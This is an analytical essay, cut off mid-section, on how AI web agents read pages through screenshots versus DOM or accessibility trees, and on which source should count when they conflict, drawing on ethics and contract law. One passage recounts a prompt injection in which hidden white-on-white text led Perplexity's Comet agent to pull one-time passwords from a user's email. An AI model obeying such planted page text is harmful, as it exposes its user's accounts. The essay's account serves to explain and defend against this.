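# When an AI agent's screenshot and page structure disagree: which should count as authoritative

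## How a web page reaches a person and an AI agent

An AI web agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to operate websites for someone. Software captures the current state of the page and passes it to the model. The model chooses an action, such as a click or some typing, and the software carries it out in a browser, then repeats the loop with the updated page. People use these agents to plan travel, fill in forms and buy things, so a misread page can cost money.

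The software can capture a page as a screenshot or as page structure. A screenshot is a picture of the page, close to what a person would see. Page structure is a text description of the page's contents, which the browser keeps for its own use and for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. The two often agree, but when they don't, anyone reviewing the agent's work has to decide whether to judge it by what a person would have seen on the screen or by what the model received. Following one page from the server to the screen shows why the two can differ.

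### From HTML to the screen

An online shop's order page might show a list of goods, a total and a button marked "Place order". The shop's server sends the page as HTML, a text file whose tags mark what each part is, along with style sheets, which set the appearance, and scripts, small programs that can change the page after it loads. The browser reads the HTML and builds the document object model (DOM), a tree in memory in which every heading, box, button and piece of text, including the order total, is a node. *Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025) describes the DOM as the page's model of its state while it runs. When a script recalculates the total, it rewrites the total's node in the DOM, and the HTML the server sent is then out of date.

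The DOM includes whatever the scripts have inserted, and it keeps invisible elements such as closed menus and error messages for errors that haven't happened. This makes it large. Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Region4Web*, counted an average of 2,473 nodes per page in a collection of tasks on 137 real websites, where the median number of actions on a page was six.

To draw the page, the browser works out which style rules apply to each node, computes the size and position of each box, and paints the boxes, some over others. Most of the loss happens at this stage. A node whose style turns off its display gets no box. Other nodes get a box but can't be seen, because the box lies under a pop-up or below the bottom edge of the window, or because the text is the same colour as the background. Drawing also adds information that the DOM lacks. Spacing, size and overlap only exist once the browser has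 laid out the page. A script can also paint words directly onto a canvas element, in which case the DOM contains the canvas but not the words. Some of what appears on the screen, such as an open drop-down list or a confirmation dialog, comes from the browser or the operating system rather than the page.

The browser also builds the accessibility tree, a reduced tree meant for screen readers, from the DOM and the styles. It leaves out decorative containers and normally anything that the styles hide completely. For each remaining element it keeps a role (button, link, text box), a name and a state (ticked, disabled, required). In one example from *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), an account of running a commercial agent, a single form field for "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree.

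The name in this tree, called the accessible name, is usually the same as the visible label. A developer can also set it separately with an attribute called aria-label, which never appears on the screen. For example, a button that shows only a magnifying glass can be given the name "Search". If a developer changes the visible text but forgets the attribute, the tree will still contain the old label. The tree also tends to lose the stacking order. Vardanyan warns that an agent working from a snapshot with the wrong stacking order may click something in the background while a dialog is open.

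Where some common kinds of content turn up, before any agent software trims the result:

| Content | DOM | Page's accessibility tree | A person's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu with its display switched off | Yes | Normally no | No |
| Button below the bottom edge of the window | Yes | Yes | After scrolling |
| White text on a white background | Yes | Yes | Not legibly |
| An aria-label on an icon | As an attribute | As the name | No |
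| Words painted on a canvas | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Confirmation dialog from the browser itself | No | No | Yes |

### Three kinds of agent, and how they act

The model in a screenshot-only agent sees only images of the screen. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes such an agent on its developer page *Computer use tool*. The model looks at screenshots of a desktop and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) place OpenAI's Operator in the same group. They consider this kind of agent close to human browsing because it works from what is on the screen.

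A structure-based agent's model receives only the DOM or the accessibility tree, as text. If the text includes off-screen elements, the agent can find a button at the bottom of a long page without scrolling. Kang and colleagues point out that the text can expose content that the page hides from human users or displays less prominently.

A hybrid agent is one whose model sees both the screenshot and the page structure. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* documents a current commercial example. The tool gives the model 27 commands by default, including one that returns the accessibility tree as text and another that returns a screenshot, and the model picks which to call. A hybrid agent therefore may not have both records at every step, and when it does, they may come from different moments. Anthropic advises developers to have the model read the tree before it takes a screenshot, partly because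 the tree often uses fewer tokens, the units in which models process (and companies bill for) text and images.

A product's name doesn't reliably indicate whether an agent uses page structure, screenshots or both. Kang and colleagues classify hybrid agents by the source each mainly relies on, so they list Browser Use, a popular open-source framework, as DOM-based. Schiepanski and Piël copied the method for their screenshot baseline from the same framework's code. Both descriptions can be right, since what the framework sends to a model can vary with its settings and version. Finding out what a model received at a given step requires checking the logs.

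Agents also differ in how they specify what to click. A screenshot-only agent gives screen coordinates, such as 512 pixels across and 742 down in Anthropic's example. An agent that reads page structure can give an element reference instead. For example, Playwright, Microsoft's software for controlling browsers, lists a submit button as "e12", and the model outputs that reference to click it. Some systems combine the two methods by drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot, so that the model can output "click 5". The software positions these boxes by parsing the DOM, as Vardanyan explains, so the marked screenshot includes some information from the page structure.

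The remaining option is for the agent to identify an element by its text label. In *StressWeb* (2026), a test of how well web agents cope with disruption, the agent can ask for the button with the text "Submit" and is told to use coordinates only if that keeps failing. *Avenir-Web* (2026), a web agent, accepts either a pixel coordinate or the visible text.

These formats fail in different ways. A click sent to a coordinate lands on whatever is there when it arrives, even if the layout has just shifted. A click sent to an element number still reaches that element if the layout moves. A click sent to a text label goes to whichever element the software matches, which may be the wrong one if the page has two "Submit" buttons. The format may also affect whether the model relies on the screenshot or the page structure when they conflict.

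### What actually reaches the model

Software alters both the screenshot of the screen and the tree describing the page before they reach the agent, so neither matches its source exactly.

A screenshot may have to be shrunk before a model can process it. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude processes an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, up to 1,568 patches on the standard tier, so a 1920×1080 screenshot is reduced to 1456×819. The high-resolution tier has a larger limit and takes the same screenshot at full size. For the browser and computer tools, Anthropic rejects oversized screenshots, so the developer's own program has to shrink them first. Small details lose the most: a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K monitor ends up about 5 pixels wide in a 1280×720 image, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026). If the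 developer has enabled it, the model can get an enlarged view of one region, but only by requesting it.

Screenshots can omit things that a person would see in the browser. In *ScaleCUA*, a project to collect training data for computer-using agents, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that the screenshot functions of Selenium and Playwright, two standard automation tools, miss everything the browser draws outside the DOM. This includes right-click menus and the back button, as well as dialogs and native drop-down lists, which can appear in the middle of a task. A person would see a dialog blocking the page, while the model gets an image of an ordinary page that doesn't respond. Anthropic describes the same problem with some drop-down menus, where the model appears to be failing the task but actually can't see the menu.

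The workaround in *ScaleCUA* intercepts the real dialog, dismisses it, and inserts a lookalike into the page with buttons that do nothing, so that the screenshot function can capture it. The model then sees a dialog that looks right but was never on a user's screen in that form. Some omissions from screenshots are intentional. Anthropic's documentation explains that when Claude Code, a coding agent, controls a Mac, its terminal window stays visible to the user but is left out of the screenshots so that the model never sees its own output.

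Text gets cut even more than images, mostly because of cost. Schiepanski and Piël note that some real DOMs exceed a megabyte, which they estimate at about a million tokens, compared with thousands for a screenshot. In their tests of the raw DOM, they cut it off at 8,192 tokens, so the model did not receive anything later on the page. They propose a gentler method that merges nested containers and deletes the sentences that an automatic score ranks as least relevant. Kwon and Lee go further and have the model choose the regions that matter for the task, then reduce each of the others to a short statement of its purpose. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, this reduced the average input per step from 6,116 tokens to 4,302, but if the model left out the region with the order total, the agent would learn what that region was for and not the amount.

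Anthropic's browser tool also limits what the model receives. By default, it returns only elements visible in the window, down to 15 levels of the tree, and the model has to request off-screen elements. The documentation tells developers to cap the output at 50,000 characters and to state in the text when they have cut it. With that notice, the model can request the rest.

### Why the two records disagree

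Much of the disagreement is unintentional. The simplest cause is timing, because software reads the structure at one moment and takes the screenshot at another, and the page may change in between. Liu and colleagues encountered this so often that they call dynamic content a core challenge of collecting web data. Reading the structure also takes time, so elements can change partway through. Their typical case is a video player's control bar, which hides itself after a moment and so appears in one record but not the other. They wait for the page to settle before capturing it and keep the mouse over the video so that the bar stays visible. This helps with known cases but not with a page that updates on its own schedule.

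The gap can be widest just after a page starts to load, because the DOM is available before the browser has finished drawing. A snapshot of the structure is stale if the page has changed since it was captured and it no longer matches the screen. Batching actions makes staleness more likely. Anthropic's browser tool, for example, lets the model request a click, some typing and pressing Enter in one turn, all based on what it last read.

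Hidden and off-screen elements are another source of disagreement between the screenshot and the page structure. Software that turns a page into text tries to filter out what a person can't see, but Liu and colleagues report that current methods leave covered and invisible elements in web data. In phone apps, when a dialog opens over a screen, the buttons underneath can stay in the structure as "ghost" targets that no longer respond. The structure can also omit visible elements. Researchers found that the macOS System Settings app had visible controls with no entry in the accessibility tree.

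Liu and colleagues build the description of a web element from more than a dozen attributes, including labels such as alternative text for images, pop-up titles and aria-labels. These attributes give the model useful information about icons, but much of it is text that no sighted user reads, and developers make mistakes in it, such as marking a plain image as a button. Developers also leave labels out. Playwright's *Vision Mode* describes a page where a gear icon is visible on the screen but missing from the snapshot, so the agent has to take a screenshot and click by coordinate to open the settings.

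Canvas applications are the extreme case because almost everything useful on the page exists only as pixels. Vardanyan gives Google Sheets, Figma and Canva as examples. An agent that relies on page structure may find the toolbar and little else. Anthropic and Playwright both recommend falling back on screenshots for these applications.

Some mismatches between the screenshot and the page structure are deliberate. An attacker can put instructions in white text on a white background, or in HTML comments, where a person won't notice them but an agent that reads the page structure will receive them. Vardanyan recounts how security researchers at Brave, a browser company, did this to Perplexity's Comet browser. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the hidden text got the agent to fetch one-time passwords from the user's email. Anthropic warns that instructions inside images can also override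 the user's, so relying on screenshots doesn't guarantee safety. Researchers also create mismatches to study agents. Kang and colleagues built a quiz page whose answer buttons have internal IDs that contradict their visible text, to test which one an agent follows. These examples don't show how often mismatches occur on live sites.

### The order page

Suppose a user tells a hybrid agent to place the order if the total is no more than £40. The agent reads the accessibility tree, which shows a total of £38. A script then updates the total. Two seconds after the agent read the tree, the software takes a screenshot, which shows £48. The model now has both figures in its input, and the agent clicks "Place order".

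This can happen without malice or a software malfunction. Anthropic's tool has a safeguard against stale references. If the model tries to use an element that the developer's program no longer recognises, the program should return an error, and the model reads the page again. The safeguard would probably not help here, because the button did not change when the total did. The reference to the button still works, so the click goes through.

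A person looking at the page at that moment would have seen £48. A screenshot-only agent would have too, if the figure was still legible after resizing. A structure-based agent working from the same snapshot would have received £38, with nothing in its input to suggest that the price had gone up.

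## Two standards and the arguments for each

Reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on the same click on the order page, depending on which standard they apply. Under the perceptual standard, the reviewer judges a step by what a reasonable person looking at the page would have seen. The screen showed £48 and the user's limit was £40, so placing the order was a mistake, whichever kind of agent did it. Under the input standard, the reviewer judges the step by what the model received before it acted. That includes the user's instruction, all images and text from the page, and any message from the software, such as a notice that it had cut the text short. It excludes anything the software failed to pass on, even if a person could easily have read it.

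| Agent that places the order | Total in the model's input | Perceptual standard | Input standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot-only | £48 | Mistake | Mistake |
| Structure-based | £38 | Mistake | Reasonable |
| Hybrid | £38, then £48 | Mistake | Mistake |

The hybrid agent also fails by the input standard, because it had two totals, one over the limit, and placed the order without finding out which was right.

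### What was on the page, who acted well and who pays

A reviewer might use either standard to settle what was on the page, whether the agent acted well, or who should bear the loss, and these questions can have different answers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a website that contradicted itself. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's site answered that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but the answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip.

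The airline's page stated its policy correctly, but its chatbot did not. The tribunal still found that Moffatt had acted reasonably in relying on the chatbot, because a customer has no reason to know that one section of a site is accurate and another isn't. It ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

The order page can be split into the same questions. The total on the page was £48. A structure-based model that received only the £38 figure acted sensibly. The user may still deserve a refund from the company that built the agent, because its software let the model buy based on an old snapshot. It is a mistake to treat the answer to one question as the answer to another, for example by arguing that the user has to pay because the model had no way to get the correct price.

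### Facts and evidence in ethics

Moral philosophers have long argued about a similar problem, because people also act without knowing everything that matters. Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong", which *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out and criticises. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong if the facts were as the available evidence gives the person decisive reason to believe, and in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong if the person's beliefs were true.

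In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman gives an example in which three views of what a person ought to do lead to different answers. Jill, a doctor, can treat a patient's skin complaint with drug A, B or C. Drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence available to her points to C. On what Zimmerman calls the Objective View, Jill ought to give A. She ought to give B on the Subjective View and C on the Prospective View, which holds that people ought to do what is probably best.

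For a shopping agent, drug A corresponds to the choice that fits the price the shop will actually charge, drug B to the choice that fits the total the model has settled on, and drug C to the choice that fits the total its input best supports. The input standard corresponds to C, not B, so a hybrid agent can't meet it just by settling on a total of £38. Jill's mistake is of this kind, since Zimmerman describes her as not making full use of the evidence.

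Screens can be wrong, so the perceptual standard is also about evidence rather than the facts. If a bug in the shop's script made the screen show £48 when the shop would charge £45, a careful viewer would be mistaken. But the evidence belongs to a different observer. The Philosophers' Magazine lists what would be wrong "given the evidence available" separately from what would be wrong "given the evidence available to her". Anyone looking at the screen could see the £48, but a structure-based agent could not.

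Zimmerman doesn't think "ought" should have a separate sense for each kind of information. If Jill asks which drug to give, a reply that names all three is useless. This is a good objection when an agent is about to click, because the agent needs one rule. It matters less for a reviewer looking back, who may want to know separately whether to refund the user and whether to change the model.

Another difficulty, raised in The Philosophers' Magazine, is that it's hard to say what someone ought to do given only a limited set of facts. If a child is drowning in a pond in front of you, you ought to jump in, but that may change if two more children are drowning just behind you. Similarly, whether it was reasonable to order based on a total of £38 depends on how old the snapshot was, whether the model had any sign of its age, and whether it could have read the page again. To apply the input standard,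 a reviewer therefore needs a record of those conditions as well as the page text.

### The case for judging by the screen

When people buy something themselves, they usually go by what they see on the screen. So when they tell an agent to buy it "if the total is no more than £40", they mean the total they would see next to the buy button. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, where the correct answer in every experiment is the value a human sees on the screen.

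Users can also check little besides the rendered page, which is what they see when they watch the agent work or look at a screenshot afterwards. Similarly, Georgia's voting machines print a voter's choices both as text and as a QR code. Voters can proofread only the text, but the scanners typically read the code. Under a 2024 state law, the text "shall constitute the official vote", and scanners may not rely on QR codes (Curl, 2026). But the state then failed to find a replacement for its counting method. Thanawala and Brumback (2026), in *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*, reported that lawmakers had put off the change until 2028.

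Germany has adopted the opposite rule for electronic invoices. Some invoice files contain a picture for people and XML, a structured text format, for software. The picture used to take precedence if the two differed. In *Ausstellung von Rechnungen nach § 14 UStG* (2024), the German finance ministry (Bundesministerium der Finanzen) explained that the XML would take precedence from 2025, when structured invoices became the rule between domestic businesses. "Readable" would then mean machine-readable. The ministry noted that software can display the XML for people to read, so a business can still check the version that counts. Shoppers have no comparable everyday tool for the accessibility tree. The argument from checking is therefore strong for ordinary websites, but it depends on the tools people have.

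The remaining argument for judging by the screen is that a user's outcome shouldn't depend on the builder's choice of input. Suppose two people give the same instruction about the same page, and one overpays only because their product reads page structure. Neither is likely to know what their product sends to the model, since even researchers describe Browser Use differently. Judging by the screen would protect both users equally and give builders a reason to fix the mismatch. This is a good argument for making the builder bear the loss, but it has little bearing on whether the model made a sensible choice.

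It also doesn't settle how to divide the loss between the builder and the shop. In the order page example, the shop's page was right before and after the update, and the agent's software caused the delay. The case would be different if the shop had left an old price in an aria-label. The Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. A blind customer who relied on the label could make much the same argument as Moffatt. The tribunal had no reason to consider whether someone using an agent could also make that argument.

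### Which viewer?

The perceptual standard refers to a reasonable human viewer, but a blind person with a screen reader perceives a page through its accessibility tree. A button might be visibly labelled "Place order" while its accessible name is still "Save basket" from an earlier version of the page. If the agent's user is blind, the reasons for the perceptual standard favour "Save basket", because that user would have done the task through the tree and would check the result there.

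Restricting the standard to sighted viewers would exclude some of the users it is supposed to protect. A better version would define the viewer as someone who perceives the page the way the agent's user does. But the same click could then be right for one user and wrong for another, so the reviewer would have to know who the user was.

Sighted people also differ in how much of a page they see. A delivery charge below the edge of the window is visible to anyone who scrolls, and small print is legible to anyone who zooms in. If the standard covered only the first view, a builder could avoid blame by using a small window. If it covered everything a person could reveal, the agent would have to open every menu before each click. The sensible middle course is to assume that the viewer scrolls and zooms as far as the task requires. Someone about to pay would look for the full total, but someone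 looking up opening hours wouldn't read the returns policy.

The perceptual standard is harder to apply when a page is changing. On live websites, Zhang and colleagues found tickers, clocks and counters whose captured structure was out of date within seconds. A person's memory of a page can go out of date just as fast. Someone who read a total of £38 and moved the mouse to the button might not notice the total change just before the click. Missing the change would be much harder to excuse if the total had been £48 for a full minute. The standard therefore has to allow for how long the information was on the screen and whether anything drew attention to it.

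Even people who are looking for a particular item sometimes miss it. Zhang and colleagues gave two people a screenshot and the page structure for each of 120 test cases, who reported the on-screen value 94 to 95% of the time and followed the conflicting structure 3% of the time. In a separate check, two people judged whether each of 250 suspect elements was visible on a phone screen, and disagreed on roughly 9%. These people knew what to look for, so a shopper with other things in mind might do worse. A reasonable viewer can be more careful than the average one, so these misses don't refute the standard. But if careful people can't agree on what a screenshot shows, the reviewer has no clear basis for deciding what the agent should have seen.

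### The case for judging by the input

An agent cannot act on information it never received. If a structure-based agent's model received a total of £38 and a limit of £40, a better model with the same input would probably also have placed the order. Calling the order a reasoning error would lead developers to retrain the model when the fault is in the software that captures the page. A reviewer who opens a screenshot afterwards can easily forget that the model never received it.

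The input standard also catches bad behaviour that happens to turn out well. The Philosophers' Magazine describes someone who takes candy from a baby for fun, not knowing it is poisoned. The theft saves the baby's life, but the thief still deserves criticism for selfishness. The same can happen on the order page if the prices are reversed. A structure-based agent receives a total of £48, and the page then updates to £38. The agent ignores the limit and places the order. The user pays £38, which is within the limit, so nothing went wrong by the perceptual standard. By the input standard, the agent disregarded its instructions, and the price may not fall the next time it does this.

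Caution can be misjudged in the same way. If that agent had declined to order at £48, the user might complain about missing a £38 sale visible on the screen. The agent would still have followed the instruction correctly, given the information it had. The complaint may be fair, but it is about the product's slow capture of the page, not the model's choice.

### Too little input, and input ignored

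The weakness of the input standard is that a builder controls what the model receives. Schiepanski and Piël cut pages off at a fixed length in their tests. If a shopping agent did the same and the delivery charge came after the cutoff, its model could overspend without making an error by the input standard. A builder could therefore make a model easier to defend by giving it less information.

One remedy is to judge the builder separately. The model had no information about the delivery charge, but the builder knew that the software cut pages short and could have tested what was lost. The builder might have had a good reason for this, such as cost, and the missing text might not have mattered for the agent's intended tasks. Selling the same agent to make purchases would be harder to defend. Another remedy is the reasonably configured agent standard, under which a reviewer judges the step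 by what a properly set-up software agent could have taken into account.

Some information is missing only because the model didn't request it, such as the off-screen elements that Anthropic's browser tool leaves out by default. The model has not received those elements, but it has a tool for getting them and, if the developer followed Anthropic's advice, a notice when the text is incomplete. Under the input standard, the reviewer can therefore fault it for paying without looking further. The model had much less reason to look if the software cut the text without including a notice.

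The opposite problem occurs when a model receives information but doesn't use it. The input standard would be useless if "received" meant "took into account", because it would then excuse every careless agent for what it overlooked. Everything in the input should therefore count as received by default. Zhang and colleagues found that this problem is common in hybrid agents, where models often read a screenshot correctly on its own but give the conflicting value from the page structure when they have both.

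There should be an exception for information that the model couldn't realistically have used. A screenshot may include a 5-pixel checkbox, for example, but the model may be unable to tell whether it is ticked. A reviewer could borrow a check from Zhang and colleagues, who crop the relevant part of the screenshot and test whether the model can read it without any page structure. The reviewer should use the image at the size the model originally received, since enlarging it could make the text easier to read. If the model reads £48 correctly from the crop, illegibility can't excuse its error. If it fails, the fault probably lies with the resizing or the model's vision, not with how it chose between the two totals. The crop doesn't show whether the model would have found the figure on a crowded page, so it makes sense to run the test on the full screenshot as well.

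### The server's record

The shop's own record of what it charged is a third candidate for the truth. Some new systems give agents direct access to such records. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes an open standard, created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, for agents that buy from businesses on a user's behalf. According to the protocol's *Checkout* documentation, each call returns the "latest authoritative checkout state", including the items and totals. An agent that buys this way gets its figures from the merchant's system instead of working them out from a web page. The figures are only as recent as the last call, so it still makes sense to request them again before paying.

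On an ordinary website, neither the user nor the agent can see the server's record before clicking. That record is usually the best evidence of how much money changed hands, but it can't be a fair test of whether the agent acted well. Two agents that were shown the same £38 price and made the same choice would be judged differently if the shop later charged one of them £48.

The server's record isn't a safe guide to who should pay either. Suppose the screen and the tree both show £38 and the shop charges £48. If the server's record were decisive, the shop could collect a price it had never displayed. Similarly, the Civil Resolution Tribunal didn't let Air Canada rely on tariff terms that the airline said protected it but didn't produce. A shop's record can establish what the shop did, but what the customer agreed to also depends on what the shop displayed.

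### Stopping to check

The other option is to treat neither version as authoritative and require an agent that finds a conflict to stop and check. Zimmerman draws on a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson that supports this kind of caution. A doctor knows that drug B will partly cure a patient. Of drugs A and C, one would cure the patient completely and the other would be fatal, but the doctor can't tell which. A conscientious doctor would prescribe drug B, even though it is certain not to be the best of the three. According to a review of Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, Zimmerman thinks cases like this refute the Objective View.

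The hybrid agent on the order page is in a similar position. It should order if the total is £38 and decline if it is £48. Checking takes extra time, so it would be worse than whichever choice was right. But suppose that an unwanted order costs the user £10, a missed sale costs £5 and checking costs a penny. If each total is equally likely to be correct, ordering loses £5 on average and declining loses £2.50. If checking would reveal the correct total, it is the cheapest option unless the agent is already almost certain.

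The error rate depends heavily on what the agent does after it finds a conflict. Zhang and colleagues tested two safeguards on four open-weight models by changing the page structure's text to point to the wrong element. The first safeguard checked the part of the screenshot the agent was about to click and refused the click if the target wasn't there. It blocked 59 to 77% of the actions where the two sources conflicted, but the error rate stayed at 96 to 100% because a refused action also left the task undone. The second safeguard searched the screen for the right element after a failed check, which lowered the error rate to between 56 and 75%. The search took about two extra model queries per action, and more on crowded phone screens.

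The safeguard that searched again applied the perceptual standard in practice, because it accepted an element only if the screenshot showed the right target. A rule that gives neither source priority will often need a similar test, since a second look may find the same conflict. On the order page, rereading the tree would probably have resolved the conflict by returning £48. But if the developer forgot to update an aria-label, rereading the tree would return the same wrong text, and the agent would have to choose a source or ask the user.

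Agents also can't stop for every difference. The Bundesministerium der Finanzen accepts small technical differences between the two parts of an invoice, such as rounding or a shortened description, as long as they remain the same invoice in substance. A shopping agent could similarly ignore a one-penny difference well below the £40 limit, but it should stop if one total is under the limit and the other is over. An agent that receives only page structure has no second version to compare, so it would have to read the page again before paying even when nothing looks wrong.

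## What law and technical rules say a person or software agent should have noticed

American courts have long had to decide what someone looking at a web page should have noticed, because websites often try to hold customers to terms the customers never read. Judges decide by studying the screen, so their approach is a version of the perceptual standard. Virginia has a separate test for software, and two international bodies have drafted rules about who is responsible for a program's actions. None of these rules was written for an agent whose screenshot and page structure disagree, but a reviewer can borrow from each.

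### How courts judge a screen

In *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, examined several screens in detail. JustAnswer runs a website where people pay to ask experts questions. The plaintiffs had each paid between $1 and $5 to ask a question. Under the site's terms of service, this also enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. When they sued, JustAnswer argued that the same terms required them to use private arbitration instead of going to court.

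The site linked to its terms but did not make users open them or separately accept them. As the court applied California law, such a page creates a contract only if it gives reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and the user then does something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously shows agreement.

The judges decided whether the notice was conspicuous by considering whether they could "fairly assume that a reasonably prudent Internet user would have seen it". This did not require proof that a particular plaintiff had seen it. They called this a visual and aesthetic analysis and looked at the size, colour, contrast and position of the text. They refused to draw up a checklist because even small differences in design can change the answer.

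The courts also considered what the user was doing. Someone opening an account or entering card details has more reason to expect terms, so they should look harder for them. This supports the idea that a reasonable viewer looks as far as the task requires. But the context also counted against JustAnswer, because a small one-off payment that starts a recurring charge calls for a clear warning.

The plaintiffs saw different pages because the site's design changed over time. Tasha Davis saw a payment page with the notice in small grey type on a grey background. The notice was paler than the other text, partly hard to read against a picture, and not directly above or below the button marked "Start my trial". The court held that it would not have drawn a reasonable user's attention. Another plaintiff saw a later version with the notice in the same colour as the other text. The court found that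 notice inadequate too, because it was still small and not next to the button.

Kseniya Godun had first seen a landing page with a notice in white on black, close to the "Start chat" button. The contrast and position were better, but the notice was in a black border outside the main frame, which the court thought made it look unimportant to the transaction.

Godun and two other plaintiffs saw payment pages with a pre-ticked box, a notice beginning "I agree" and a button marked "Connect now". The court held that the wording failed because nothing explained that clicking the button would count as agreement. It did not decide whether the notice was visible enough. It might have decided differently if users had ticked the box themselves. None of the five plaintiffs in the appeal had agreed to the terms, so they did not have to arbitrate.

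The visibility requirement depends on features that an accessibility tree mostly leaves out. The tree would list a faint grey link and a large red button in much the same way, each as a role and a name. An agent that reads the tree could therefore receive as ordinary text a notice that the court thought a person would miss. The format matters less for the wording requirement, because neither a screenshot nor a tree could supply the missing explanation that "Connect now" meant agreement.

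Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the court's opinion, added a concurrence criticising the precedents behind it. The trial judge had found the links on the last set of payment pages inconspicuous, partly because they were only underlined. Nelson thought a reasonably prudent person would recognise them as links. Nelson also objected to requiring an explicit phrase such as "By clicking", and urged the court to follow the federal appeals court covering New York in returning to ordinary contract law, which looks at what people's words and conduct reasonably mean in context.

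According to the law firm Proskauer, two more federal appeals courts ruled on similar notices in 2026 and reached opposite results. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks*, a subscription page had two large red buttons above small grey text, which linked to the terms and said that users agreed to them "by subscribing". A majority of the Eleventh Circuit panel held that the terms did not bind the customer, because the buttons and surrounding clutter overshadowed the link.

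In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, the Sixth Circuit held that the customer had agreed to arbitrate. The notice sat just below the button on a fairly simple page, the link was a contrasting blue, and a second page repeated the notice. The judges still called visibility a close question and agreed that the small type was a legitimate concern.

Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the pages, but judges also disagreed about the same page. The Eleventh Circuit panel was divided, and the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had found the type too small and the page too distracting. Reviewers of agent runs should expect similar disputes about faint or cluttered text. These disputes are not a reason to abandon the perceptual standard, because a total in ordinary type beside the "Place order" button is a much easier case.

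The cases also depended on records. In *Godun*, the court knew what the landing page had looked like for only one plaintiff. In *Dahdah*, the customer's second visit had a different format, so the ruling covered only the first and third visits. Proskauer advises businesses to keep timestamped screenshots of each version and logs of what users did. For an agent, such records would show what a person could have seen at each step, but not what text the software sent to the model. A company that keeps only screenshots can therefore apply the perceptual standard but not the input standard.

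### Virginia's test for software

None of these plaintiffs was using an AI agent, but a law that Virginia passed in 2000 and amended in 2004 covers software that acts as a customer. The Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-501.2. Definitions* defines "conspicuous" separately for people and for electronic agents. In the same law, *§ 59.1-501.13:1. Opportunity to review* (2004) also sets separate rules for when a person and an electronic agent have had a chance to review a contract's terms.

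| Requirement | For a person | For an electronic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous term | A reasonable person ought to have noticed it | A reasonably configured agent could take it into account or react to it without a person reviewing the record |
| Opportunity to review | The term ought to come to a reasonable person's attention, and the person can review it | A reasonably configured agent could react to it |
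| Term that blocks the next step | Conspicuous if the person can't proceed without acting on it | Conspicuous if the agent can't proceed without acting on it |

Whether a term is conspicuous depends on what a person should notice or what an agent can process. Capitals, larger type and contrasting colours can make a term conspicuous to a person, but the statute doesn't list them for agents. A pale grey delivery charge might therefore fail the test for a person but pass it for an agent, if the charge is ordinary text in the DOM. A charge painted on a canvas in large red letters might pass for a person but fail for an agent, if a reasonably configured agent reads only page structure. A required checkbox should pass for both, since neither can continue without dealing with it.

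The statute defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds on someone's behalf without a person reviewing the action at the time. A shopping agent that pays by itself fits this definition. If the agent shows the user the order and waits for approval, the test for people would probably apply to that step, because the user has reviewed it.

The reasonably configured agent standard comes from this statute. Unlike the input standard, it depends on what a hypothetical agent would have received, not on what the agent that placed the order received. If a builder's software cuts off the page before the delivery charge, the input standard excuses the model. But if a reasonably configured agent would have received the charge, the shop presented it well enough under Virginia's test, and the builder can't rely on the gap in its own software.

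This fixes a weakness in the input standard but stretches the statute. Virginia's tests determine whether the seller presented a term properly, not how well the buyer's software performed. Using them to judge the software assumes that the actual agent should have dealt with any term a good agent could have dealt with. That assumption is reasonable for a price the agent needs before it can buy, but less so for every clause in a long contract.

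The biggest gap is that the definitions section, which covers 66 terms including "electronic agent", doesn't define "reasonably configured". It doesn't specify whether such an agent has to process images, scroll down the page or reread the total before paying. On the order page, an agent that checked both the screenshot and the page structure could have taken the £48 into account, but an agent with only the old snapshot could not. If both are reasonable configurations, it is unclear whether the £48 was conspicuous.

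If existing rules don't settle what an agent should have noticed, a court could look to industry practice. Anthropic, for example, advises developers to tell the model when they have cut the page text short, so omitting that notice would be some evidence of a poor configuration. The cost of a check and the agent's purpose should matter too. An agent that summarises articles may not need a fresh screenshot before every action, while an agent that spends money has a stronger reason to get one. Reasonable practice would also change as products improve, so a reviewer would need to judge the agent by the practice at the time of the purchase.

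The statute is also narrow, covering only contracts to create, modify, transfer or license computer information, such as a software licence or paid access to a database. It does not cover an order for shoes merely because the buyer and seller communicate by computer. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted the uniform act on which it is based.

The definition of "conspicuous" for agents is also limited, because it applies only to a term in a record "intended to evoke a response by an electronic agent". A data feed for automated buyers would qualify, but it is harder to argue that an ordinary shop page designed for people does. The section on the opportunity to review does not contain that limit, so an agent on an ordinary page might have had a chance to review a term even if that definition did not apply.

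Under Virginia's definition of "receipt", an electronic notice can count as received once it is in a system that the recipient uses for such notices, in a form that the system can process. Nobody has to read it, but it doesn't count if the sender knows that the recipient can't access it there. By analogy, a page could count as received once it reached the agent's software, even if the model got only part of it, which is a broader test than the input standard.

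### Model rules on who answers for the agent

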